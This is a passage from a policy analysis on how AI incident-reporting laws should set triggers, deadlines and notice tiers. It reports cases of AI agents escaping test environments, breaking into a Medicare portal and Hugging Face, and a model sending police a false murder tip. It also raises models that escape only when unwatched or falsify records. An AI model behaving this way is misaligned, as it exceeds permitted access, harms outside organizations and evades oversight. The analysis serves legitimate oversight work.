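Whether near-miss reports should be mandatory remains an open question. In the industries Wei and Heim studied, near-miss systems tend to be voluntary, while mandates generally cover severe harm. The best-known success is in aviation, where NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has run a voluntary reporting system since 1975. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the aviation regulator cannot use them for enforcement, with some exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports.

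Railroads tried the same approach, also with NASA in charge, and only 23 of 800 companies took part. Some of those later withdrew because they thought the program was ineffective.

Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would follow aviation's example, because they compete with one another and have been reluctant to share technical details of their models. Some of aviation's other reporting programs also depend on labor unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

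GovAI wants near-miss reports to be mandatory. In its September 2026 brief, Zaheed Kara notes that several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but the public learned of that year's incidents by other routes. Kara adds that even limited, voluntary investigations found concrete lessons for building safer systems.

The record shows that the laws missed these incidents. It is weaker evidence that a duty to report near misses would have caught the warnings, because a developer can report only the near misses that its staff recognize, and OpenAI's staff missed the meaning of some early signals.

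GovAI also recommends covering incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. In the American states, the harm threshold is the bigger obstacle, since the definition already covers models used only internally. In Europe, the stage of development matters more, because lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to research prototypes. A good reason to settle that dispute in favor of coverage is that the models developers use internally will most often be more capable than the public ones and may run with fewer safeguards, as Arnold and Llerena point out.

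### One escaped agent, three triggers

Suppose a developer is testing how well an unreleased model can carry out cyberattacks. An agent gets out of the closed test environment and onto another of the developer's machines, which has internet access. A monitoring tool alerts the staff, who shut the agent down before it contacts any outside system.

If the law requires reports only for realized harm, the developer doesn't have to file one. CIRCIA's test, if it applied, probably wouldn't require a report either, unless the machine held something valuable, such as administrators' credentials. The government would hear about the weakness only if a later agent used it to hurt someone.

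If the law lists reportable events, whether a report is due depends on the list. An entry for weight theft would not cover this case, but one for loss of control might. *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets the FRONTIER Act to mean that any model that breaks out of its test environment has evaded its developer's control, so a report would be due within 72 hours. Its author, who is not a lawyer, wants Congress to write that interpretation into the bill. A developer could reply that its staff stopped the agent within minutes and never lost control. Listing "an agent leaves its test environment without permission" as a reportable event would settle that dispute.

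Lists are easy to apply but cover only what their drafters foresaw. Few drafters would have thought to include a model filing visa applications, for example. Listing an event also gives developers a reason to make it rarer. If escape attempts are listed, the commentary notes, a developer might train a model that doesn't try to escape, or one that tries only when nobody is watching. Either would reduce the number of reports, so a falling count would not prove that models had become safer.

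Arnold and Llerena prefer a trigger based on new information about risk. They would have developers report what is most likely to change the government's or public's understanding, such as unexpected behavior, signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and safety or security failures. Under this approach, the escape matters less than what it revealed. If an engineer had left a connection open by mistake and the agent used it, the developer may have little to report beyond a security lapse. If the agent found a software flaw that nobody knew about, the developer should report it, especially if earlier tests had suggested that the model lacked the skill.

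This trigger most closely matches the reason for wanting the report, and it would let officials stop collecting events they already understand. But it relies on the developer to judge how surprised it ought to be. Arnold and Llerena's objection to the deception category also applies here, since the developer may not know whether the agent did anything new until it has investigated.

CISA faced the same problem when Congress told it to consider the novelty of an attacker's methods. It decided against using novelty as a test, partly because the agency and the victim might both be unable to tell how new a method was when the report was due. It also wanted reports of old techniques coming back into use.

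To reduce the difficulty, legislators could require a notice when an event may reveal something new, even if the developer is not sure that it does. They could also require developers to record, before a test, what they expect the model to be able to do, so that officials can compare the result with the prediction.

| Trigger | Must the developer report the escaped agent? | Main advantage | Main weakness |
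|---|---|---|---|
| Realized harm | No | Few reports, all about serious events | The government learns of a weakness only after it has hurt someone |
| Listed event | Yes, if the list includes escapes | Developers can apply it quickly and consistently | Misses events that nobody thought to list |
| New information about risk | Yes, if the escape revealed an unexpected ability or failure | Covers surprises and can drop familiar events | The developer judges what counts as new |

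A list of reportable events with a catch-all for unexpected ones would work better than any single trigger. A harm threshold could still help determine how much the developer has to report.

### Light notices and full reports

The state AI laws require reports only for events serious enough to justify a full investigation, but the form is short enough to suit a minor mishap. Arnold and Llerena suggest matching the threshold to the amount of work a report takes. A law can require brief reports for many kinds of event and reserve more demanding reports for narrow categories.

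Earlier proposals also had two levels but made the lower one optional. In 2024 CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, proposed a hybrid of mandatory and voluntary reporting. A similar plan appears in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and could choose whether to report near misses and operational failures. The railroads' experience shows that an optional level can produce few reports. Making the light notice mandatory avoids that risk but adds some paperwork.

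A light notice might fit on one page. The developer would identify the model and the limit or safeguard that failed, and state whether the event affected anyone outside the developer and whether the danger continued. The developer would not need to explain the cause, and could group repeated minor events into a periodic list. A full report, with a timeline and an analysis of causes, would be due after a death or serious injury, major damage, the theft of model weights or a break-in at an outside organization.

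The authority should also be able to request a full report after reading any notice. This would largely solve the problem of unknown facts, because nobody would have to decide on the first day whether an agent had deceived its developer or increased catastrophic risk. The developer would report the escape, and an official who found it troubling could request the full report.

Under this design, OpenAI would have had to file a light notice about the agents its staff found on July 5, 2026, in control of a shared software service. If an official had read it before OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations, days before the breach of Hugging Face, they might have asked what had changed. This is speculative and assumes the office had someone with the skill to ask.

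The Frontier Model Forum's objection about buried signals therefore still applies, but it is weaker, since only a handful of firms would file notices and officials can sort short notices that all use the same fields. Officials would still need a method for deciding which notices to pursue. The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others includes the method for triaging incident information among the early choices that will shape California's system for years.

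The objection about candor is harder to answer. A lawyer may spend as long on a one-page notice as on a ten-page report if either could be used in court, so lower-tier reports will take less work in practice only if the law limits how others can use them. Legislators could at least protect the forum's sharing arrangements by having the event itself trigger the duty to report, so that telling another developer about the event never creates a new duty.

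The boundary between the tiers will also need to change over time. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have narrow rulemaking powers to adjust it, because some events will matter less once people understand them. The hundredth escape through a familiar kind of flaw may belong in a quarterly list, while a behavior nobody has seen before may need a full report. CIRCIA lets CISA raise its threshold but not lower it below the minimum that Congress set. An AI regulator would need to be able to both raise and lower its threshold, but California's officials cannot currently change the definition of a critical safety incident at all.

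## When should the clock start, and how long should it run?

A reporting law has to set a deadline and define when the clock starts. The starting point can matter more than the number of hours or days, though legislators tend to argue about the number. In two of the best-documented AI cases of 2026, most of the delay came before the developer knew that anything had happened, and the deadlines in the state laws do not limit that part of the delay.

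### Four moments

Hoefer sees at least three different clocks in one of those cases, a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. For comparing laws, it helps to separate four moments:

- occurrence, when the agent acts or the harm begins
- detection, when a person or a monitoring tool notices something odd
- recognition, when the developer concludes that it has something to report
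- notification, when the report reaches whoever needs it.

Detection does not guarantee recognition. OpenAI's staff let a flagged test continue two weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

CIRCIA's 72-hour clock starts at recognition, when an organization forms a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so the deadline limits only the last of the three intervals. An organization could spend a month deciding what it was looking at and still report on time. CISA tried to prevent this in its 2024 proposal by saying that the preliminary analysis should take hours rather than days, and that technical experts would usually form the belief without waiting for executives. The New York and Illinois AI laws use the phrase "reasonable belief" without this explanation.

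California's 15 days run from "discovering" the critical safety incident, which could mean first noticing the event or concluding that it meets the legal definition. Under the first reading, the developer has to both investigate and report within the 15 days, so the deadline is tighter than it looks. Under the second, the trigger is much the same as CIRCIA's, but the developer has five times as long to report. A developer's lawyer would prefer the second reading, particularly for the deception category.

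A clock that starts when a developer recognizes an incident as reportable may never start. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that agents filling a dormant wiki fit neither category cleanly. If OpenAI's leaders never concluded that the wiki incident was reportable, such a clock never started.

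The state forms make these delays hard to see. They collect the date of the incident, and the office knows when the report arrived, but they don't collect the dates when the developer detected the event and understood it. An official in Sacramento therefore could not tell from the form alone whether a company had met the 15-day deadline. Every report should include all four dates.

### Hidden intrusions and hidden behavior

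Cyber intrusions also go unnoticed. In the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated in 2024, attackers had been inside the network for a median of 11 days before anyone detected them (*M-Trends 2025*). In 57% of cases, the victim first heard about the intrusion from someone else, such as the police, a security company or the attacker demanding a ransom. Some attackers go undetected for much longer. The tampered SolarWinds updates went out in the spring of 2020, and it was December before one of the victims, a security company, noticed.

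So a clock that starts at discovery leaves a gap in cybersecurity too. The gap matters less there because many outsiders are looking for intruders and some laws deal with slow detection separately. NIS2, for example, requires organizations to manage their security risks as well as report incidents.

Latent harm is a bigger problem for frontier AI, partly because a dangerous condition can date from training. A model might learn during training to falsify records when a task goes badly, then behave well for months because nobody gives it such a task. Wei and Heim also cite research suggesting that capabilities can emerge unexpectedly after release and create types of incident that nobody anticipated. It is hard to say whether such an incident "occurred" when the developer trained the model, when the model first misbehaved or when somebody was first hurt. Ordinary software can also contain flaws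 for years, but cyber reporting laws generally don't require a report until someone exploits one.

Other behavior is discovered only when someone searches old logs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes one such search, which found four incidents, or about one for every 120 million transcripts. In each, a configuration mistake had connected a supposedly offline test environment to the open internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, so a reviewer skimming a transcript might have mistaken it for a normal exercise. A developer has one advantage over the victim of a hack, since it may already hold a full record of what the agent did, but someone still has to review that record to find the incident.

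The hardest harms to detect appear only across many conversations. Suppose a model gives slightly wrong advice about combining two medicines in one conversation out of every 10,000. No single transcript would worry a reviewer much, and the patients who became ill would have no reason to discuss their cases with each other. A developer could find the pattern by analyzing many conversations together, or a hospital might notice an unusual number of cases and never connect them to the model. A reporting deadline would therefore have no obvious start date.

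Outsiders are also less likely to alert the developer. Hugging Face caught its intruder, and independent researchers found the German wiki, but an organization that receives an odd message or web request has little reason to suspect an AI company. Police in Philadelphia, for example, received a tip that appeared to come from a member of the public.

### The Philadelphia tip

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. It was taking part in an automated test that involved making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, but the page did not contain a description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide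 Tip* (2026).

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. This would have made the incident harder to recognize, since anyone checking the run against the written instructions might have found no clear violation.

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police said the tip had gone to spam and never reached homicide investigators, and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

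Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair, although in Philadelphia the impact was minimal partly because a spam filter caught the tip. If a detective had read it, the department could have spent weeks looking for a witness who did not exist.

Of the 81 days between the tip and the notice, 72 passed before Anthropic knew about the incident. A law requiring notice on the day of discovery would have brought the notice forward by nine days.

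The dates also illustrate how differently the possible clocks would run, although no reporting law clearly applied, and under the state laws a report would normally go to a state office rather than to the police. The calculation assumes that Anthropic recognized what had happened on the day it discovered the tip.

| Clock | Deadline | Notice on October 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours from discovery | October 1 | 6 days late |
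| 15 days from discovery | October 13 | 6 days early |
| 72 hours from occurrence | July 21 | 78 days late |
| 15 days from occurrence | August 2 | 66 days late |

The 72-hour result depends on that assumption. If Anthropic needed until October 4 to form a reasonable belief about what the model had done, notice on October 7 would have been on time. With a short deadline, whether a company is late can depend on a few days of investigation that only the company can describe.

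Both occurrence-based deadlines expired at least eight weeks before Anthropic knew about the tip. A developer can't meet a deadline that passes before it learns of the event, and a fine for missing one would give it a reason not to report anything it found late. Occurrence-based deadlines work when the organization itself performs the act that starts the clock, as with CIRCIA's deadline for reporting a ransom payment. The nearest equivalent for a developer might be its own response, such as shutting down an agent or taking a system offline because of what the agent did. Staff know the date of that response, and nobody needs to argue about what they believed.

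The time since the event occurred is still worth recording. If a developer took more than 30 days to detect an event, a law could require it to explain why in its report. That would give developers some incentive to detect events sooner without making late discovery an offense.

Another option is to start the clock when the developer should have known about the incident. Under US health privacy rules, a breach of patient data counts as discovered on the first day the organization knew about it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. Applying that standard to AI would require defining diligent monitoring, and the industry is some way from agreeing on a definition. After Anthropic's earlier test incidents, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, sent the company a follow-up letter asking whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who, if anyone,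 was responsible for reviewing them. The office also asked again whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before July 23, because the company's reply had not addressed that question when the office raised it in August. Regulators would find it hard to enforce a "should have known" clock against a company without seeing its answers to such questions.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case involved a much longer delay after detection. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed, using documents that the government released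 to parliament.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company's email to Services Australia, which runs the portal, arrived at 2:42 a.m. on September 10. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 54 days until OpenAI noticed the breach and another 30 until it told the government, for a total of 84. Stone uses an American date for the breach and an Australian date for the email. Using either country's time for both gives 83 days.

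The email then sat unread for almost 36 hours. OpenAI had sent it to an address for security tips from the public, which Services Australia staff checked once a day. They confirmed the flaw in the portal on September 15. The prime minister's office and the country's senior cybersecurity officials did not hear about the email for nine days. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on September 22, 12 days after the email, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on *The Guardian*. When the breach became public, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

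Stone was shocked that OpenAI used this inbox, since the company had roughly 75 employees in Australia and a lobbying firm that knew how to reach ministers. The inbox was for reports about security flaws, but it was better suited to an outsider who had spotted a flaw than to a company reporting that its own agent had exploited one.

If the law treats a notice as complete when the developer sends it, that email will count as a success. A better rule would require an acknowledgment from someone responsible for the affected system, and a telephone call from the developer if none arrives. Where a developer cannot find the right person, a national cybersecurity agency could pass on the warning. The government caused some of the delay in Australia, though, and no deadline for OpenAI would have shortened the time the news took to reach the prime minister's office.

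OpenAI says it wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its five-paragraph email identified the affected page, described the flaw in general terms and said OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The wait is hard to justify, because the company could probably have written most of that in mid-August. In the meantime, anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it.

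On September 28, OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the unauthorized access and for how it handled the response. The next day it found another case, in which its agents had accessed a New South Wales government website and non-public historical data on bushfires. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Reviewing Its Agents' Activity Costs Over $500,000 a Day* (2026) relays that OpenAI told the state government and the national signals intelligence agency after a 48-hour review, and that the case was public by October 2. OpenAI had cut the time between detection and notice from a month to a few days. But the access dated from June, so it had gone undetected for at least 91 days, much longer than the Medicare breach had.

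These AI cases do not give a typical detection time to compare with Mandiant's 11 days, because OpenAI and Anthropic found them by searching old records, which will mostly turn up events that live monitoring missed. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach within about ten days of the break-in. Still, the Australian and Philadelphia cases show that the undetected interval can be the longest of the three, even at companies with large security teams.

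### Fast notice and slow analysis

The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines which implicitly assume a finished root-cause analysis either lead to premature, unreliable reports or place unrealistic burdens on the companies that file them. The Hugging Face case supports this. OpenAI published its full technical report, including the earlier warnings, on August 26, 36 days after its first post. If it had been required to explain the causes within 72 hours, its explanation would have been much poorer.

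However, a first notice does not need to explain causes, which the developer can report later. Hugging Face gave its users sound advice even though the company had guessed wrongly about the attacker. Healey argues that a report exists to help someone make a decision. If so, it should arrive while that decision is still open. An organization whose systems an agent has entered may need to fix a flaw, change its passwords or save its own logs before they expire.

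Arnold and Llerena think only a small subset of the most severe incidents needs a rapid response from law enforcement and others. Many events, including the Hugging Face breach, could have slower deadlines, which would let companies concentrate on containing the problem. Where rapid reporting would get in the way, they suggest a simple initial notice, then a thorough report once the event is over or officials ask for it. This makes sense for reports to a government that is mainly trying to learn. It is less persuasive for reports to the victims of a break-in, and in the Medicare case the government was itself a victim.

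Developers should give affected parties a separate, faster notice. This requirement should not depend on whether the event meets the definition of a critical safety incident, because Services Australia had to fix the same flaw either way. A developer could be required to send the notice once it has good reason to think that an agent, without permission, entered an organization's systems or gave it false information. OpenAI's review in the New South Wales case suggests that a 48-hour deadline is achievable, even when the evidence is months old. In the notice, the developer would explain what the agent did and when, what is still unknown, and whom to call.

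Such a short deadline will produce some false alarms. A small organization may lose a day checking for a break-in that never happened, and Stone points out that even unsuccessful attempts can create work for the targets' security teams. A developer should be able to state how confident it is and withdraw a mistaken notice without penalty. The false alarms seem worth accepting, since the developer is usually the only one that knows there is anything to check.

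A deadline of 72 hours from reasonable belief is sensible for a light notice to the authority, but it needs to be paired with a limit on how long a developer can take to recognize an incident. A law could require the notice within 72 hours of reasonable belief or 15 days of the first unexplained alert, whichever comes first. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by August 26 at the latest, about two weeks before its email. The early warning in the Hugging Face case would not have started the 15-day clock, because OpenAI's staff thought they had explained the alert.

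Developers could explain the causes in a later report. The EU code requires a final report within 60 days of the end of the incident, which looks reasonable given how long OpenAI took with the Hugging Face incident. But a developer can delay declaring an incident over, so the authority should also get an interim account after about a month, even if the investigation is still open. Hoefer notes that federal guidance already calls on developers to reconstruct what their agents did, analyze root causes and strengthen controls before restarting the system. The restart date could therefore serve as a second deadline, since a developer confident enough to resume a test should be able to explain why the last one went wrong.

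### Reports on a schedule

Periodic reports are due whether or not anyone has recognized an incident, so they avoid some of the argument about what should trigger a report. Arnold and Llerena favor them for models that the public cannot use. They cite METR and other evaluators, who think a regular schedule saves time and removes the incentive to rush an assessment just before a release. Anthropic already publishes risk reports every three to six months under its own safety policy, and California's summaries of internal-use risk follow a similar schedule.

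A quarterly report is too slow to serve as a warning, because an event at the start of a quarter could go unreported for three months, longer than either Philadelphia or Services Australia waited. Quarterly reporting suits minor events, recurring patterns and changes in how often something happens. Quarterly reports are also the best place to look for harms that appear only across many conversations, since the developer can compare one period with the next.

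A periodic report on its own contains only what the developer has noticed. Reporting clocks that start at discovery have the same weakness, and both favor companies that search less. Requiring developers to search their logs at set intervals would reduce that advantage. They would look for listed behaviors, such as unexpected internet access or form submissions to real organizations, and report how many runs they searched and what they found, even if they found nothing.

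The interval between searches matters a good deal. If Anthropic had searched at the end of each quarter, it would have found the Philadelphia tip on September 30, two days later than it did. A search at the end of each month could have found it on July 31, after 13 days. Both calculations assume that Anthropic would have known what to look for, and a list made after the Hugging Face breach might well have left out police tip forms. Whenever developers discover an incident, they should therefore search older logs again for similar behavior. Anthropic found the Medicare breach this way, during a review that followed the Hugging Face breach.

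The obvious objection is cost. *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to go through 50 petabytes of data. A year at that rate would cost over $180 million, more than a third of the annual revenue of a company at California's $500 million threshold. Much of the expense presumably comes from working through a large backlog at once, and a smaller developer would have fewer runs to check. Even so, searching everything equally often would be wasteful.

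The interval between searches could depend on what the agents can reach. Runs with live internet access or reduced safeguards might need a search every month, and runs on isolated machines much less often, if somebody has verified the isolation. Developers could then do fewer searches by connecting fewer tests to the internet. Anthropic has gone further, turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches behavior like the false tip.

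Customer conversations need different treatment from test logs. Searching test logs mostly exposes the developer's own work, but searching ordinary use for harmful patterns means examining what people have told a chatbot about their health, jobs or families. Some business customers also pay for services that keep no records. A duty to search customer conversations would have to rely on automated checks and aggregate counts, and legislators would have to accept that others, such as doctors, will discover some harms before developers do.

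## What changes when only a few firms report?

CISA designed its rule for hundreds of thousands of organizations, while the frontier AI laws apply to perhaps a dozen. With so few companies reporting, an authority can learn little from counting reports and will struggle to publish them without revealing who filed them. But its staff can study every case and get to know every company.

CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), estimated that 316,244 organizations would be covered and would file 210,525 reports by the end of 2033. That total includes supplements and repeat reports from the same organization, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If reporting had started in 2026, it would have averaged about 26,000 reports a year, or one per organization every 12 years. CISA put the cost at $2.6 billion over 11 years, with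 $1.4 billion falling on industry and $1.2 billion on the federal government.

No official count of frontier developers seems to exist. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, describes the compute and revenue thresholds without estimating how many companies meet them. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) says that New York's law and announcements name no companies. New York should have a partial list soon, because large developers must register by January 1, 2027. Smaller developers don't have to register, though they must report incidents.

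*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides the best proxy for now. It assesses the frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Some of the twelve may fall below the legal threshold, and some companies above it may not have published a framework. Even if the true number is twice as high, it is tiny compared with CISA's.

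### What a quiet year can prove

CISA wants many reports so that it can identify trends and tell a coordinated campaign from isolated attacks. When companies warned that it would be overwhelmed by data, the agency answered that technology could handle the volume and that it worried more about getting too few reports. It quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who told senators after the SolarWinds attack that investigators with more information are more likely to see a pattern.

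A frontier AI office will receive very few reports. Suppose it receives none for a year, and assume that reportable incidents happen independently at a steady average rate of r a year. The chance of a year with no incidents is then e^(−r), where e is about 2.718. That chance is 37% if the average is one incident a year, 14% if it is two, and 5% if it is three. So at 95% confidence, a year without reports rules out only rates above about three a year.

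That calculation assumes that developers report every incident. If they report only half, the limit doubles to six a year, and if they report one in five, it rises to 15. The office usually will not know what share they report. With full reporting, five consecutive years without a report would lower the limit to 0.6 a year, but the models would change too much in that time to expect a steady rate.

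Increases are just as hard to interpret. A rise from two reports one year to six the next could be chance. If eight reports arrived over two years and the underlying rate didn't change, the second year would get six or more of them about one time in seven. On the same assumptions, CISA could be confident that a rise from 26,000 reports to 27,000 was real.

AI incidents do not come to light independently, either. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) note that after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, other developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Ten reports might therefore reflect one discovery and nine searches it prompted.

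An office can partly solve this problem by counting test runs as well as incidents, because even a few developers have millions of runs each. If a developer searches a million runs and finds no incidents, the same arithmetic gives an upper limit on the rate of about three per million, provided the search would have caught them. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found four incidents, which is consistent with a true rate between one in 47 million and one in 440 million. The uncertainty is greater than that range suggests, because the four incidents had similar causes. Still, a rate per run would show officials whether a drop in incidents meant that agents were behaving better or that developers were running fewer tests, which an annual count cannot do.

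### Twelve names are hard to hide

CIRCIA requires CISA to remove details that identify the victim before sharing information from reports with the public. This works reasonably well when the victim is one of thousands of hospitals.

California has made a similar promise about a much smaller group. Under SB 53's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on January 1, 2027, with others due annually after that.

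Removing a developer's name will not hide its identity for long. If each yes-or-no fact halves the number of candidates, four facts are enough to single out one company among 12, while singling out one organization among 316,244 takes 19. Three of the four might be whether the developer publishes its weights, whether the incident happened during internal use, and whether the model was built for coding. Readers may also recognize the incident from the news, as they would if a summary mentioned agents that broke out of a cyber evaluation and into a platform hosting AI models.

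Competitors can work out even more, because they can subtract their own reports. If the summary covers two incidents, a developer that reported one of them knows that a rival reported the other.

Aggregation does little to hide which firms reported when there are only two or three incidents. Statistical agencies often withhold figures that rest on only a few respondents, and if California did the same, it might have nothing to publish. The office must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, and a developer's lawyer could argue that this covers most of the useful technical detail.

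*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help officials compare reports, but it would not make the companies behind them harder to identify, because the same dozen companies report in every state.

California's first summary may well be empty, since three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites "dozens of recent incidents" of models escaping tests and exploiting outside platforms as a reason for tougher rules, but legislators would learn nothing about those incidents from an empty summary.

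The legislature would do better to drop the promise of anonymity where the office can't keep it. The office could name a developer that has already made an incident public. For other incidents, it could say which safeguard failed but leave out the model and the month. Developers should assume that their competitors will guess the details it leaves out.

### Knowing every company

When only a few firms report, an agency can afford to examine each report closely. The table compares CISA's forecast with an estimate by California's Department of Justice, which expected to need $2 million a year and eight staff to handle reports, investigate and enforce SB 53. The estimate is only a rough guide because the department seems to have assumed that it would receive the reports itself, whereas the final law gives that job to the Office of Emergency Services.

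| | CIRCIA | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations that must report | 316,244 | About 12 |
| Government cost per year | About $109 million | About $2 million |
| Government cost per organization per year | About $345 | About $167,000 |

California would spend about a fiftieth as much as CISA in total, but almost 500 times as much per company. With that budget, officials could read every report closely, interview the engineers and ask follow-up questions. Even if each of the 12 developers filed a short notice every week, the office would receive only 624 a year.

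The rules can also be more demanding. CISA expected industry's largest cost to be becoming familiar with the rule, because several hundred thousand organizations would have to read it, and most would rarely use it. That is a good reason for CISA to keep its form simple and seldom change it. When a dozen companies with large legal departments have to read a rule, an authority can ask for long reports and revise the questions each year as models change.

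Early warning is also easier. An AI office could call every frontier developer in a morning and ask each to check for the same fault, whereas CISA has to write alerts for organizations it doesn't know. But many of the organizations at risk from a misbehaving agent are not developers, as the Medicare and Philadelphia cases showed. To reach them, the office would need help from an agency such as CISA that already sends warnings to a wide audience.

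All of this requires staff. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire for New York's office only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state's attorney general has since created a separate AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

### Capture and trade secrets

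Working closely with a few companies increases the risk of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. An official who depends on the same dozen companies for technical explanations may become reluctant to annoy them. The companies are also rich, and each has a strong interest in how the office interprets a definition.

Frontier developers already influence the rules. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that tech industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a blueprint in which a frontier developer proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then overriding the states. Depending on the wording, that could stop California from broadening its own definition of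 an incident. But developers do not always push for weaker rules. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reported that OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to expand SB 53's safeguards.

The pool of experts is also small. According to the Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, by Ziosi and others, one of its contributors has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, one Anthropic and one OpenAI. The contributor now at Anthropic, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also helped lead the state's 2025 expert report on which SB 53 is based. The state needs rules on when officials may take jobs with the companies they oversee, though these moves are not evidence of wrongdoing. An office that refused to hire anyone with industry ties might not find enough people who understand the reports.

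Companies that report also worry about officials changing jobs, because an official who has read all the reports and then joins one developer brings knowledge of the others' secrets. Most organizations covered by CIRCIA do not compete with one another, and even a rival hospital gains little from learning how hackers got into another hospital's systems. But a frontier developer's report could reveal how it trains its agents or what an unreleased model can do, and every other company that reports is a potential competitor.

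Confidentiality rules reduce this risk. Under SB 53, only staff with a specific need to know may see summaries of internal-use risk. The same approach could work for incident reports if developers put sensitive technical details in a separate annex. When the office warns other developers, it could describe the failure and how to check for it without explaining how the reporting company built its system.

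### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Companies in many industries exchange cyber threat information through trusted groups. The nearest AI counterpart is the voluntary agreement that Frontier Model Forum members signed in March 2025. The forum has six members, so perhaps half of frontier developers take part.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members can share under the agreement: flaws in models, such as new jailbreaks; attempts to steal or tamper with models; and signs of dangerous capabilities, including help with weapons, offensive hacking and the ability to act autonomously. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security. A company could write a new safety test or create training data to close a known gap, but it couldn't use the information to make its product more appealing.

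The forum also had to protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which limits how far competitors may cooperate. Before the agreement, it tried the simpler approach of alerting researchers at other companies when Anthropic published jailbreak findings or OpenAI released threat reports.

After a year, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful work. These are plausible benefits, but the update gives no example of an incident that sharing prevented. It also gives no figures for how much each member shared, so an outsider can't tell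 whether all six contribute or one or two supply most of the information.

The agreement is also a poor fit for control incidents. A member could report an agent's escape as evidence of a dangerous capability, but the categories describe weaknesses, attackers and abilities, and do not mention harm a model has already done to someone else. Governments and victims are not part of the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum said in slides for a NIST workshop that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting." An authority should therefore treat the agreement as a way for developers to help one another, and still require its own reports.

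### Should more people report?

Matias and Zhang, writing for the Citizens and Technology Lab, argue that New York's law leaves out too many of the people who see AI go wrong. They would judge risk by how autonomously a system acts, where it operates and what tools it can use, instead of by training compute. They also want companies along the whole supply chain to report, from the one that trains a model to those that deploy it.

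Their case is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can run without the maker's knowledge. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a worm, a program that copies itself between machines, and that the worm could change its strategy as it spread. If somebody released such a worm, the company that trained the model might have nothing to report. California's law doesn't help here, because it only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their less powerful models and places no duty on companies that make only less powerful models.

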